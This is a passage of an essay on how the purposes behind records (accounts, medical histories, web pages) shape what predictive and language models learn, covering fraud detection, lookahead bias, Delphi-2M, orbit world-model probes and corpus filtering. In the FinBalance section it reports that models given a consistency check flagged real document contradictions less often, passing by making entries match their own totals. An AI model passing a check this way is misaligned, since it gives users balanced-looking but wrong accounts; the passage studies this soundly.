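Accounts go through several checks that medical records mostly lack. One is double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction in at least two accounts. A credit sale of pumps, for example, adds the same amount to revenue and to the money customers owe. If the bookkeeper enters only one side, the totals disagree. Leaving an old heart attack out of a patient's record causes no such mismatch. But double entry does not catch a transaction recorded in the wrong account. If a firm spends 100 on repairs and records it as the purchase of a machine, it overstates its profit, but its books still balance.

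Outside auditors can ask a company's customers whether they owe the money its accounts record. Insurers also audit hospitals, but mostly to check a payment, whereas a company's auditor gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole. Cash provides a further check, because an invented sale leaves a debt that nobody pays, though this can take years to show. *Financial misstatement detection* (Zavitsanos, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2021) puts the average delay in detecting a misstatement at two to three years.

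Developers train fraud detectors on the misstatements that came to light. Leaving false accusations aside, a report's chance of being labelled as misstated is

chance of a label = (chance of a misstatement) · (chance that somebody finds it).

An accounting fraud detector may give a firm a high score because it resembles firms that misstate their accounts, or because it resembles firms that regulators investigate. Undetected frauds are counted as honest reports in both the training data and the test data, so the test can't measure how many of them the detector misses.

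Testing a detector on too large a share of misstated reports can make it look much better than it is. About 1% of the 32,443 American annual reports that Zavitsanos and colleagues examined were misstated, but many earlier studies used equal numbers of misstated and honest reports. If a detector flags 80% of misstated reports and 20% of honest ones, 80% of its flags will be correct in a balanced test. Among 1,000 reports with 1% misstated, it would flag 8 misstated reports and 198 honest ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

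Many studies also split reports into training and test sets at random. A company that misstates its accounts often does so for several years in a row, so its 2001 report can end up in the training set and its 2002 report in the test set. The detector can then flag the 2002 report just by recognising the company.

Zavitsanos and colleagues trained simple models to detect misstatements using three years of company reports, then tested them on reports from the next year. Models that used the text of the reports did much better than models that used the financial figures, but a model given only the company's name did almost as well as those given the text. Keeping the reports in date order was not enough to keep later information out of training, because the training labels included misstatements that the companies had not yet corrected by the test year.

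The researchers then labelled each misstatement as honest in the training data unless the company had corrected it by the test year. Almost 40% of the positive training labels disappeared, and the models performed similarly badly whether they used text, figures or both. Leaving out the two most recent years, which had the most undiscovered misstatements, made the results worse. The researchers suggest that business conditions may have changed between the training years and the test year. Their models mostly counted words, so a modern language model might find more in the same reports, but its training data would still lack labels for the undiscovered misstatements.

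### Forecasts and remembered outcomes

Earnings forecasts avoid the problem of undetected cases because every surviving firm eventually reports its earnings. But the target is still an entry in a record. A model that learns to spot when a pump maker has underestimated returned goods can correctly predict lower earnings next year without learning anything about the demand for pumps.

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 financial statements without company names and asked whether earnings would rise or fall. According to CXO Advisory's *AIs for Financial Statement Analysis?*, GPT-4 was right 60% of the time, compared with 53% for the consensus of human analysts. The statements covered 15,401 firms between 1968 and 2023, and the analysts' forecasts covered 3,152 of them.

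For most of those years, GPT-4's training text would have included news of what later happened to the firms. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions did not come from memory. Removing company names makes recall harder but may not prevent it, since an unusual set of figures could still identify a large company.

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) developed a way to measure how much a model remembers. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The combined probability of "up" and "down" shows how strongly the model recalls an outcome, rightly or wrongly. In July 2020, for example, the camera company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by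 about 318% the next day. The model gave "up" a probability of 99.99% with no news about Kodak in the prompt. For dates after December 2023, when the model's training text ended, the recall measure fell almost to zero.

The researchers then had the model forecast share prices from news headlines. A forecast one step more favourable was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. Where recall was one standard deviation stronger, this difference in returns was 0.067 percentage points larger, or about a third of the original effect. In forecasts of companies' investment spending based on calls with investors, the corresponding increase was 12%. Neither effect was statistically significant in the period after the training text ended, as would be expected if memory had contaminated the earlier forecasts, although the later period was short.

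ABFER's *Discussion* (2026), a set of conference slides on the study, points out that the model's forecasts could still predict outcomes in that later period. Memory therefore seems to explain only part of the apparent skill. In *DatedGPT*, Yan and Tang cite a more obvious case, in which a model asked to predict companies' 2020 risks from 2019 calls mentioned Covid-19 in 6.8% of its answers. They propose training models only on text written before a given date.

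*Caution Ahead* (2023) attributes much of AI models' apparent superiority in accounting and finance to this kind of hindsight and to poor numerical reasoning. The second explanation is less convincing now that models have become far better at mathematics. Hindsight remains a problem, because a more capable model may well remember more. It is much less of a problem in medicine, where newspapers rarely report what happened to a patient.

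### Reports written for machines

Firms know that software reads their reports, and some seem to write with this in mind. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) used automated downloads of companies' filings to estimate how many of each firm's readers were machines. Firms with more machine readers produced files that were easier for software to process. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, and investors' programs began to use it. Firms with many machine readers then used those words less, relative to negative words from an older, general-purpose list.

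Doctors who word their notes so that coders can use them do something similar. But a hospital's wording mostly affects its payments, whereas these firms were responding to the models. A model trained on reports from before 2011 would have learned that few negative words meant good news, and then rated some later reports too favourably.

### AI bookkeepers

Language models can now also do bookkeeping. Researchers can test this more exactly than medical coding, because they can invent a company and decide what happened in it. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), accounting experts wrote 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies, with deliberate contradictions in the documents. The tasks included matching bank records to the ledger and working out expenses that the company owed but had not yet paid.

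In July 2026 the best of nine models on the APEX-Accounting benchmark, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' criteria. No model completed more than 21.5% of the tasks correctly at least once in eight attempts, and none completed more than 2.6% correctly on all eight. According to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, about seven in ten failures by the top three models were errors of reasoning. A model might find a discrepancy early on, then omit or contradict it in its final entry. The AI judge saw only the final answer, so it could not tell whether a correct figure came from sound work.

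Mistakes can also build up over time, because one month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes a test of AI models on a year of records from a real software company. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those calculated by human accountants, but the models became less accurate as the year went on.

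*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could produce a balance sheet from invoices, contracts and bank statements. Several of the models were smaller or older than the best available, and the most accurate one got 46% of its balance sheets exactly right. The models' individual entries were often more accurate than their totals. DeepSeek Chat got 6.7% of its balance sheets right, but when the researchers added up its entries themselves, 47.3% were right.

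In a smaller set of cases, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, so an auditor who traced one of them to its source would find an invoice for something else.

The researchers also tested an automatic consistency check. A program added up each model's entries and pointed out where the totals differed from its balance sheet, such as reported current assets of $48,500 when the entries implied $51,300. The model could then revise its answer once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three families of models.

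Some of the document sets contained a contradiction, such as two different closing balances for the same bank account. The right response was to report the problem instead of producing a balance sheet. With the consistency check, the smaller models identified these contradictions 13 to 52 percentage points less often. The check compared a model's entries only with its own totals, so a model could pass by making those agree, even when the documents contained a contradiction.

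## Whether larger models recover what lies behind the records

A model can predict the next entry in a patient's record without having learned how the illness develops. Optimists expect a large enough model to learn this anyway, because understanding disease is the best guide to what doctors will record next. Sceptics reply that a model may predict the record just as well using shortcuts. Training loss fell steadily as the Comet models grew, which is consistent with both views, so we need other evidence to decide between them.

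### Delphi-2M in Britain and Denmark

In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Shmatko, Jung and colleagues adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to medical histories. They trained their model, Delphi-2M, on the histories of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a study that recruited about 500,000 British volunteers between 2006 and 2010. Each history gives the person's age at the first record of each diagnosis, out of 1,256 possible diagnoses, and the age at death if the person died. The model also receives the person's sex, weight category, and smoking and drinking habits, but does not predict them. It has only 2.2 million parameters, because larger versions did no better with this amount of data.

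Delphi-2M predicts when the next event will happen as well as what it will be. It estimates a daily rate for every disease, and the next event is whichever one occurs first. Suppose the rate for gout is 3 per 100,000 days and the rates for all other events add up to 27. Gout then has a 3 in 30 chance of being the next event, and the average wait for any event is 100,000 / 30 = 3,333 days, or about nine years. Delphi-2M simulates futures as Comet does, but also draws a waiting time for each event.

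Delphi-2M's average AUC among people of the same sex and similar age was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. It predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors use. In its simulated histories starting from age 60, only about 17% of diagnoses were correct in the first year and under 14% twenty years later, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone.

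The researchers then ran the model, without retraining, on the records of 1.93 million Danes. They gave it each person's history up to the start of 2016 and tested it on diagnoses from 2017. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a British test with the same one-year gap. Diseases that were easy to predict in Britain were mostly easy to predict in Denmark too, with a correlation of 0.76. The Danish records contained nothing about smoking, drinking or weight, which may explain some of the small drop.

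Delphi-2M did not do much worse in Denmark than in Britain, but it could still have learned mostly the habits of British record-keepers, because the two countries' records have a lot in common. Both fund health care mainly through taxes and use the ICD, and the researchers made the data more alike by keeping only first diagnoses and removing codes that UK Biobank lacked. The AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would be no lower if Danish hospitals recorded every disease half as often as British hospitals.

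### Missing hospital records

UK Biobank compiled its histories from questionnaires, general practices, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registers. Some of these sources did not cover every participant or every period. When a person's hospital records are missing, all the diagnoses that only hospitals record are missing too. A single hospital entry therefore shows that the hospital source covers this person, so more such entries may follow.

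Shmatko and colleagues tested whether Delphi-2M had learned this by identifying which source supplied each disease's records and comparing the model's predictions for people with and without an earlier hospital entry. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rate was on average ten times higher for people with any other hospital entry in their history. For septicaemia (blood poisoning), which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, it was eight times higher. Diseases recorded mostly by the same source also raised each other's predicted rates more than diseases from different sources did.

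Shmatko and colleagues concluded that some of these associations are artefacts of how UK Biobank assembled its data, while others may reflect real illness. Someone who has already been in hospital is probably frailer than someone who hasn't, and septicaemia can follow an operation. The researchers did not estimate how much of the eightfold difference reflected real illness.

Missing data could explain all of the eightfold difference or only a small part of it, depending on how complete the hospital records were. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1% risk of septicaemia, and hospital records cover only 500 of them. Among those covered, 200 have an earlier hospital entry, and their chance of a recorded case is 1%. The other 800 people include 300 who are covered and have the same 1% chance. The remaining 500 are not covered, and other sources would record only 7% of their cases. The average chance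 for the 800 is therefore 0.42%, so an earlier hospital entry multiplies the predicted rate by 2.4 even though everyone has the same risk. If almost nobody without an earlier hospital entry were covered, the factor could approach 14 (1 / 0.07).

The Delphi-2M team did correct for another quirk of the data. Volunteers had to be alive to join UK Biobank, so the histories contain no deaths before recruitment, which is also when staff recorded smoking, drinking and weight. A model could easily learn to predict a higher risk of death just because these entries had appeared. To prevent this, the researchers randomly moved the dates of the entries up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later. Supporters of the third view would approve of the correction, though the researchers acknowledge that it probably also weakened the true effects of smoking, drinking and weight.

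Another way to deal with gaps is to leave people out. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* describes a test on UK Biobank that excluded participants with no general practice or hospital entries before recruitment, or none after it. This rule and a requirement for complete demographic details reduced the group from 502,489 people to 387,464. The rule removes many people whose records are missing, but also healthy people who had no reason to see a doctor.

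Some of what Delphi-2M learned seems to reflect disease itself. The model's predicted risk of death rises sharply after a septicaemia diagnosis and soon falls almost to the average, but after a cancer diagnosis it stays high for years. A conventional statistical analysis of the same data gave similar results. Coding habits are unlikely to produce this pattern, because the deaths come from official registers.

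### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Nobody has a complete description of how illness develops, so researchers cannot check a medical model against one, as they can in physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in later positions.

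In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could also predict planets' paths, because he had found that they were ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their model had found anything like Newton's law.

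Their method, the inductive bias probe, looks at how a model generalises from a few examples. For the orbits, it worked like this:

1. The researchers chose the quantities that determine a planet's motion under Newton's laws, namely the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Together these are called the state.
2. They invented 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples. The answer in each task was a different weighted sum of the quantities in the state, so it depended on nothing else.
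3. They fine-tuned (trained further) a separate copy of the model on each task.
4. They gave all 100 copies the same new orbits and collected their answers.
5. They compared the orbits in pairs. If the model relies on the state, two orbits in nearly the same state should get similar answers from each copy, and two orbits in very different states should usually get different ones.
6. They repeated the comparison with simple models that received the true state, to show what a good result would look like.

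The probe tests whether the model's guesses follow the state, not whether they are right, because many rules could fit 100 examples. The orbit model's guesses mostly didn't follow the state; it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so the force did not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when they applied it to a simple model that received the true state.

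The researchers found a possible reason in the board game Othello. They trained models on lists of moves, and the models almost always predicted legal next moves. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced one with pieces in the wrong places but the same legal moves as the real board. The model had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

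The same thing could happen with diagnosis codes. In the earlier example of a clinic that codes sparingly and a hospital that codes readily, a patient with a 12% risk of illness had a 16.6% chance of receiving a code at the hospital, while a patient at the clinic would need a risk of about 40% to have the same chance. A model that predicts only this code can treat the two patients as identical without losing accuracy. If it must also predict their blood tests and deaths, telling them apart can improve its predictions.

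A model can do poorly on the probe and still have learned something useful. In Othello, a transformer trained on game transcripts did no better on the probe than an untrained one. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to predict whether there were more black or white pieces on the board, the one trained on transcripts was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%.

### Does fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

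In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit model did contain information about forces and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the trained model unchanged and fitted a linear formula to estimate the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The same kind of formula applied directly to the positions reached only 0.45. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

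They suggest that the fine-tuning data were too narrow. Every star in the data had the same mass, so the model could fit the examples with a shortcut that worked only for stars of that mass. As a result, its internal signals for a planet's speed and distance from the star weakened.

A correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83% of the variation in force, so the model contained the information, but only approximately. Being able to extract the force with a linear formula also doesn't show that the model uses it to predict orbits. The two studies are compatible, because a model can contain a good deal of information about a process and still fail to apply it when developers adapt it to a new task, as they usually do with such models.

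Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested several models that were poor at predicting a simulated supernova. When they used the linear formula to recover the energy of the gas from these models, the average error was 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, apparently because the models had learned the new task from scratch. Similarly, if a model trained on claims predicts kidney function well after fine-tuning on laboratory results, it may have learned to do so mostly from those results.

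### Changing the model instead of adding data

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the orbit model's design for its failure. They made three changes:

- **Positions as numbers.** The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, it had no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead.
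- **Noise in training.** Small errors build up when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions. The researchers added random errors to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to cope with them.
- **A shorter memory.** They let the model see only the last two positions instead of a long history.

The model learned Kepler's ellipses with only the first two changes, but it needed the third to learn Newton's forces. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear formula could recover from the model's internal activity.

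| | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet (Newton) | 99.9% | about 90% |
| Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) | about 90% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy of long forecasts | lower | higher |

The model with the longer memory made better forecasts, probably because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Anyone who chose between the two models by their predictions would therefore have picked the one that represented forces less accurately. This seriously weakens the argument that better prediction brings a model closer to the underlying process.

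More data helped, but less than a better design did. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to learn equally well which bins were close together. With 7,000 bins, the gains from extra data slowed markedly, while cutting the number to 128 greatly improved the results.

Liu and colleagues knew which design to choose because they already knew Newton's laws, under which a planet's next position depends on its current position and velocity. Two recent positions are enough to determine both. Their task was also easier than the original because the sun always had the same mass. If its mass had varied, two positions would not have been enough to predict the third. Nobody knows of a similar rule for illness, and a medical model that saw only the last two entries would miss a heart attack from ten years ago.

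Later work has had only partial success with less drastic changes. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained models on orbits with varying masses. Training a model to also predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut its average forecasting error across five training runs by 84%. They then fine-tuned several models to predict forces and scored the predicted direction from −1 (opposite) to 1 (exactly right). A standard model scored 0.34. The best version, which used positions relative to the star and an extra training task about changes over time, scored 0.54, although this rests on a single training run.

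Another of their changes reduced the error in predicted positions by more than two thirds. Again, the model did not become more faithful to the physics, and its predicted orbits conserved angular momentum less well.

### Orbits and payment records

The orbit experiments gave the models far better data than any hospital could. The simulator recorded every position at regular intervals, with no gaps and no errors beyond rounding, and a planet's path doesn't depend on who measures it or how they will use the result. If a model can fail to learn the underlying law even from such data, we shouldn't assume that a model trained on insurance claims has learned the biology of disease.

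The next entry in a medical claim depends on the patient's illness, the doctor's decision to test for it and the hospital's reasons for coding it, whereas a planet's next position depends only on physics. A model that recovered the physics behind orbits might therefore still fail to recover the illness behind claims. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) treats a patient's history as the joint product of hidden disease, treatment decisions and the process of observation. A model that perfectly recovered what produces the entries would have learned all three, and somebody would still have to separate the disease from the other two.

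The people who write records can also change their behaviour when others use a model's predictions, whereas using the law of gravity to predict orbits doesn't change the law. If an insurer starts to set payments using a model's predictions, hospitals have a reason to record whatever raises those payments. Companies similarly changed the wording of their reports when software began to read them.

### Tests that separate illness from record-keeping

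*Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) warns that a model's simulated histories can seem plausible without being clinically valid. Shmatko and colleagues trained a second version of Delphi-2M entirely on histories simulated by the first, and it achieved an AUC of 0.74 on real participants. The simulated histories preserved most of the useful patterns in the data, but presumably also the patterns caused by missing hospital records.

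A better test is to move a model to a system that pays differently for the same diagnosis. For example, developers could train a model to predict deaths in traditional Medicare and then apply it to Medicare Advantage members. If it relied on codes that insurers record more intensively, it would predict too many deaths. The developers would have to compare predicted deaths with actual deaths, because the AUC might not change. They would also have to allow for healthier people joining Medicare Advantage, which would make the predictions too high even if the coding were identical.

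Researchers can also remove a person's hospital entries and see how far the predicted risk of septicaemia falls. Some of the fall would be justified, since those entries may describe serious illness. A more revealing test would be to add or remove one hospital entry that has little to do with infection, such as a cataract. If this alone changed the predicted risk severalfold, the model would be responding to the source rather than the disease. Researchers could also retrain the model with a marker showing which sources cover each person and period. If the eightfold difference for septicaemia then fell to twofold, most of the original difference would have come from missing data.

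The most direct test of whether a model recovers what lies behind the records is to have it predict a laboratory measurement. Delphi-2M's results for diabetes suggest this would be hard. A single HbA1c blood test predicted diabetes diagnoses better than the model did, even up to two years ahead. The comparison somewhat favours the blood test, because doctors use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes, but it still shows that people's past diagnoses left out a good deal about their blood sugar.

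UK Biobank would be a good source of such measurements, because it took blood from its volunteers at recruitment whether or not a doctor suspected illness. Developers could ask a model to predict HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, from the earlier history of volunteers who had no diabetes code. If the model identified those with high blood sugar more accurately than a prediction based on age, sex and the number of past entries, it would have learned something about the disease that no doctor had yet recorded.

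The developers could also adapt the inductive bias probe to medicine by using measured kidney function as the state. They would fine-tune copies of a model on small tasks that depend only on kidney function, then compare the copies' answers for patients with the same kidney function but different insurers. If the answers consistently differed between insurers, the model would be relying on the insurers' recording habits. The objection that Internò and colleagues raised about orbits would apply here too, so the developers should also check what they can recover from the model with a linear formula before any fine-tuning.

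## Whether language-model training text is like administrative records

A language model's pretraining corpus, the body of text on which it first learns to predict the next token, comes mostly from web pages. Few of their authors were billing an insurer, but many had some purpose besides describing the world. A shop wants to sell its boots, and a company has to satisfy the stock-market regulator. To compare such text with administrative records, we can ask three questions:

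- Did the author write for somebody who pays, ranks or inspects?
- Did that interest change the content?
- Does the text leave out the activity it is about?

For an insurance claim, the answer to all three questions is yes. The hospital writes the claim to get paid, payment rules influence the codes, and the claim omits the scan and the doctor's doubts. For web text, the answers vary widely by type of page.

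### Who web pages are written for

Leading developers rarely publish their training text, so the available measurements come from open corpora. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with duplicates and obvious junk removed. A large language model labelled a sample of the pages by format, and a small classifier trained on those labels then labelled the rest.

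The researchers then ran two quality filters, programs that score pages so developers can keep the best (here, about 15% of the text). FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext gives higher scores to pages that resemble a reference collection, mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The first five rows of the table are formats in which an organisation usually promotes or protects itself.

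| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisations' own news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and adverts | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Legal notices | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Total of the five above | 19.4% | 8.8% | 5.2% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
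| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

By this count, about 20% of the text was promotional or legal before filtering, and between 5% and 10% was afterwards. The true share is probably higher, because a page's format doesn't reveal its author's motive. For example, a personal blogger may earn a commission on every tent she recommends. The spam category includes pages stuffed with search keywords, but not a readable article whose author picked the topic because many people search for it. Academics also write for reviewers who decide whether to publish their work.

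A second audit used different categories and got a similar figure for commercial text. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) puts 10.8% of its English data in a class that covers adverts and commercial sites. Another 23.6% received more than one label, and some of that may be partly promotional. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, gives a much higher figure. It says that adverts, lifestyle news, and entertainment and sports news make up most of the open web data sampled, but that total includes ordinary journalism as well as adverts.

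The Yuan developers cut the advertising and added more text on finance, law, manufacturing and health care. They may have replaced advertisers with other authors who have a stake in what they write, since people write many financial and legal documents to satisfy a rule.

Such choices by developers can change a corpus greatly. Tutorials make up 3.6% of the text that Wettig and colleagues started with, but 15.9% of the corpus described in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which contains very few adverts or legal notices. Filtering is therefore part of the recording process for language models, because it determines which writing becomes training data, much as a coder decides which conditions in a chart become codes.

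Filters mostly don't check whether a page is true. The *CuraWeb* (2026) filter rejects pages mainly for garbled text, broken sentences and clutter, and much less for factual errors. A fluent product page with a false claim could easily pass.

Filters also change whose accounts remain in the data. Before filtering, there was about six times as much text from product pages as from user reviews. FineWeb-Edu raised the ratio to about twenty because it removed buyers' reviews even more thoroughly than sellers' product pages. DCLM-fasttext lowered it to a little over two. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues tested 16 filtering methods and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language, the variety that many Black Americans speak.

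### Corpora of filings, patents and court papers

A few corpora consist largely of administrative records, mainly because of copyright. Anyone may reuse text written by US federal employees, and court decisions and patents are also mostly free to use. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, collected 132 million documents that they judged legally safe to train on. By their estimate, these contain about 1,348 billion tokens:

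| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings with the US stock-market regulator (SEC) | 975 | 72% |
| Court records and decisions | 95 | 7% |
| Patents | 82 | 6% |
| Everything else, mostly government publications | 196 | 15% |

Almost every author in this corpus wrote for an authority or on behalf of one. Bommarito and colleagues argue that government documents have often gone through expert review and are more reliable than much of the web. Their argument is plausible for their examples, which include food-safety advice on cooking a turducken and protocols for testing vitamins. It is less convincing for the corpus as a whole, because nearly three quarters of it consists of filings written by companies, not officials.

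Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, also used only text that is free to use, but drew on 30 much more varied sources. They included patents going back to 1782, court decisions and British parliamentary debates, along with research papers, old books, computer code, transcripts of online videos, and question-and-answer sites. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a filtered and rebalanced version of this text. These models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computation but on ordinary web data. The Llama models date from 2023 and are far behind today's best, but the comparison suggests that a corpus can include plenty of official text without making a model perform worse.

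In a controlled comparison, Kandpal and colleagues found that models trained on their corpus were substantially better than models trained on KL3M, which they describe as almost exclusively government documents. This doesn't by itself show that administrative text makes poor training data, because KL3M is also smaller and much less varied. A model trained mostly on stock-market filings would probably do poorly on questions about everyday life even if companies had been fully candid in every filing.

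### How an author's purpose changes the content

Company filings provide the best evidence that writers' interests can change what they write. As described earlier, fewer firms report small losses than expected, and firms whose reports had many machine readers cut back on words that investors' software counted as negative. Clinical notes worded to support a bill are a similar case. The effect of these interests on the documents is well supported, but any effect on a language model trained on them is an inference. A model trained on thousands of filings might learn to describe companies too favourably, or it might learn that companies describe themselves this way.

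For marketing copy, we know more about the models trained on it and less about how the text is slanted. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained small models, each on one kind of web text, and gave them nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The model trained on adverts and commercial sites was among the three worst, along with those trained on song lyrics and machine translations. All three did worse than guessing on a set of hard school science questions.

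This shows that promotional text is poor preparation for such tests, perhaps simply because adverts contain little science. The researchers didn't test whether the model believed the adverts. Whether an author has a stake in the subject also seems to be a poor guide to how useful the text is for training. Opinion pieces, which include reviews and sermons, produced one of the better models, and adding them to a mix of instructions and descriptions improved it considerably. News articles, whose authors are supposed to be impartial, produced one of the weaker models.

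Wettig and colleagues got a similarly mixed result when they searched for the best blend of formats. They trained 512 very small models on different blends and used the results to predict which blend would do best on two common tests. That blend cut product pages from 11.5% to 5.3% of the text and organisations' own news from 3.4% to 0.6%. Training a larger model on it raised the model's average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 53.4%. But the blend also removed almost all user reviews, although reviewers have less reason than sellers to hide a product's faults. Developers who choose text by test scores will remove some self-interested writing, but only as a side effect of seeking higher scores.

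At least one kind of model has misclassified text written for search engines. Deas and colleagues used a classifier to find African American Language in web corpora, then asked native speakers to check a sample. The speakers found features of the language in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Some of the other texts were posts by companies' social media accounts, which imitated the language to sell something. The classifier is much simpler than a language model, so a modern model might not make the same mistake.

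Scientific papers have a different problem, because researchers usually write up what worked. A chemist who tried nine catalysts before finding a good one may describe only the tenth. Suppose that 100 laboratories each try a new method and it works in 20 of them. If 15 of the successful laboratories publish their result and only 4 of the other 80 do, 79% of the 19 published papers will report success. Every paper may be accurate, but a reader who relied on them would expect the method to work about four times as often as it does.

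A language model trained on those papers has no direct way to find the 81 missing attempts. It might therefore be too optimistic about new experiments, but this is again an inference. Its training text may also include researchers' complaints about unpublished failures, and it could in principle allow for those failures.

### Events too ordinary to mention

People also leave things out when they gain nothing by it. In 2013 Gordon and Van Durme argued that this is a serious obstacle for any system that learns about the world from counts in text. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) restate the argument in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* with the well-known example that "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe". Everybody knows that people breathe, so there is rarely a reason to write it down. A system that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would rank murder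 as more common than breathing.

The argument depends on the difference between two quantities:

mentions of an event = (how often it happens) · (chance that somebody mentions it).

People are much less likely to write about ordinary events than surprising ones, so counts in text don't give the right proportions. This gap between how often people write about things and how often they happen is called reporting bias. Diagnosis codes have a similar bias when their sensitivity differs between patients, but in text the most typical cases are the most likely to go unrecorded.

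In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The clinic staff Garfinkel and Bittner studied did much the same when they kept sparse files for colleagues who already knew the routines. Both relied on their audience's background knowledge, which a model has to get from somewhere else.

### The colour of a banana

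Colour is convenient for testing reporting bias because most people can say what colour a banana is. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) points out that "green banana" is about 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana" (332% more frequent) in Google's collection of digitised books. This could happen even if most bananas are yellow, if writers mention the colour of green ones far more often. Suppose writers come across 900 yellow bananas and 100 green ones, and mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 39% of the green ones. They will then write "yellow banana" 9 times and "green banana" 39 times.

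Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. These ratings gave a separate measure to check text against, as chart review does for diagnosis codes. They then grouped the objects by how much their colour varies. In the digitised books, a colour word came directly before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. Writers were therefore least likely to mention the colour when readers could guess it.

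The language models that Paik and colleagues tested had picked up the problem from their training text. For objects with one typical colour, the most frequent colour in the digitised books was right 43.9% of the time. The best model in each of three families, all small by current standards, was right between 34.3% and 42.9% of the time. The models' answers also matched the text more closely than they matched people's ratings. Models trained on images as well as text had the problem too, but less severely.

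A year later, much larger models did far better. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested several families of models on the same 521 objects. The table shows how often two of these families, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, gave the right answer for objects with one typical colour after seeing five solved examples. The GPT-3 sizes are estimates from outside OpenAI.

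| Model | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from digitised books | – | 43.9% |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0% |
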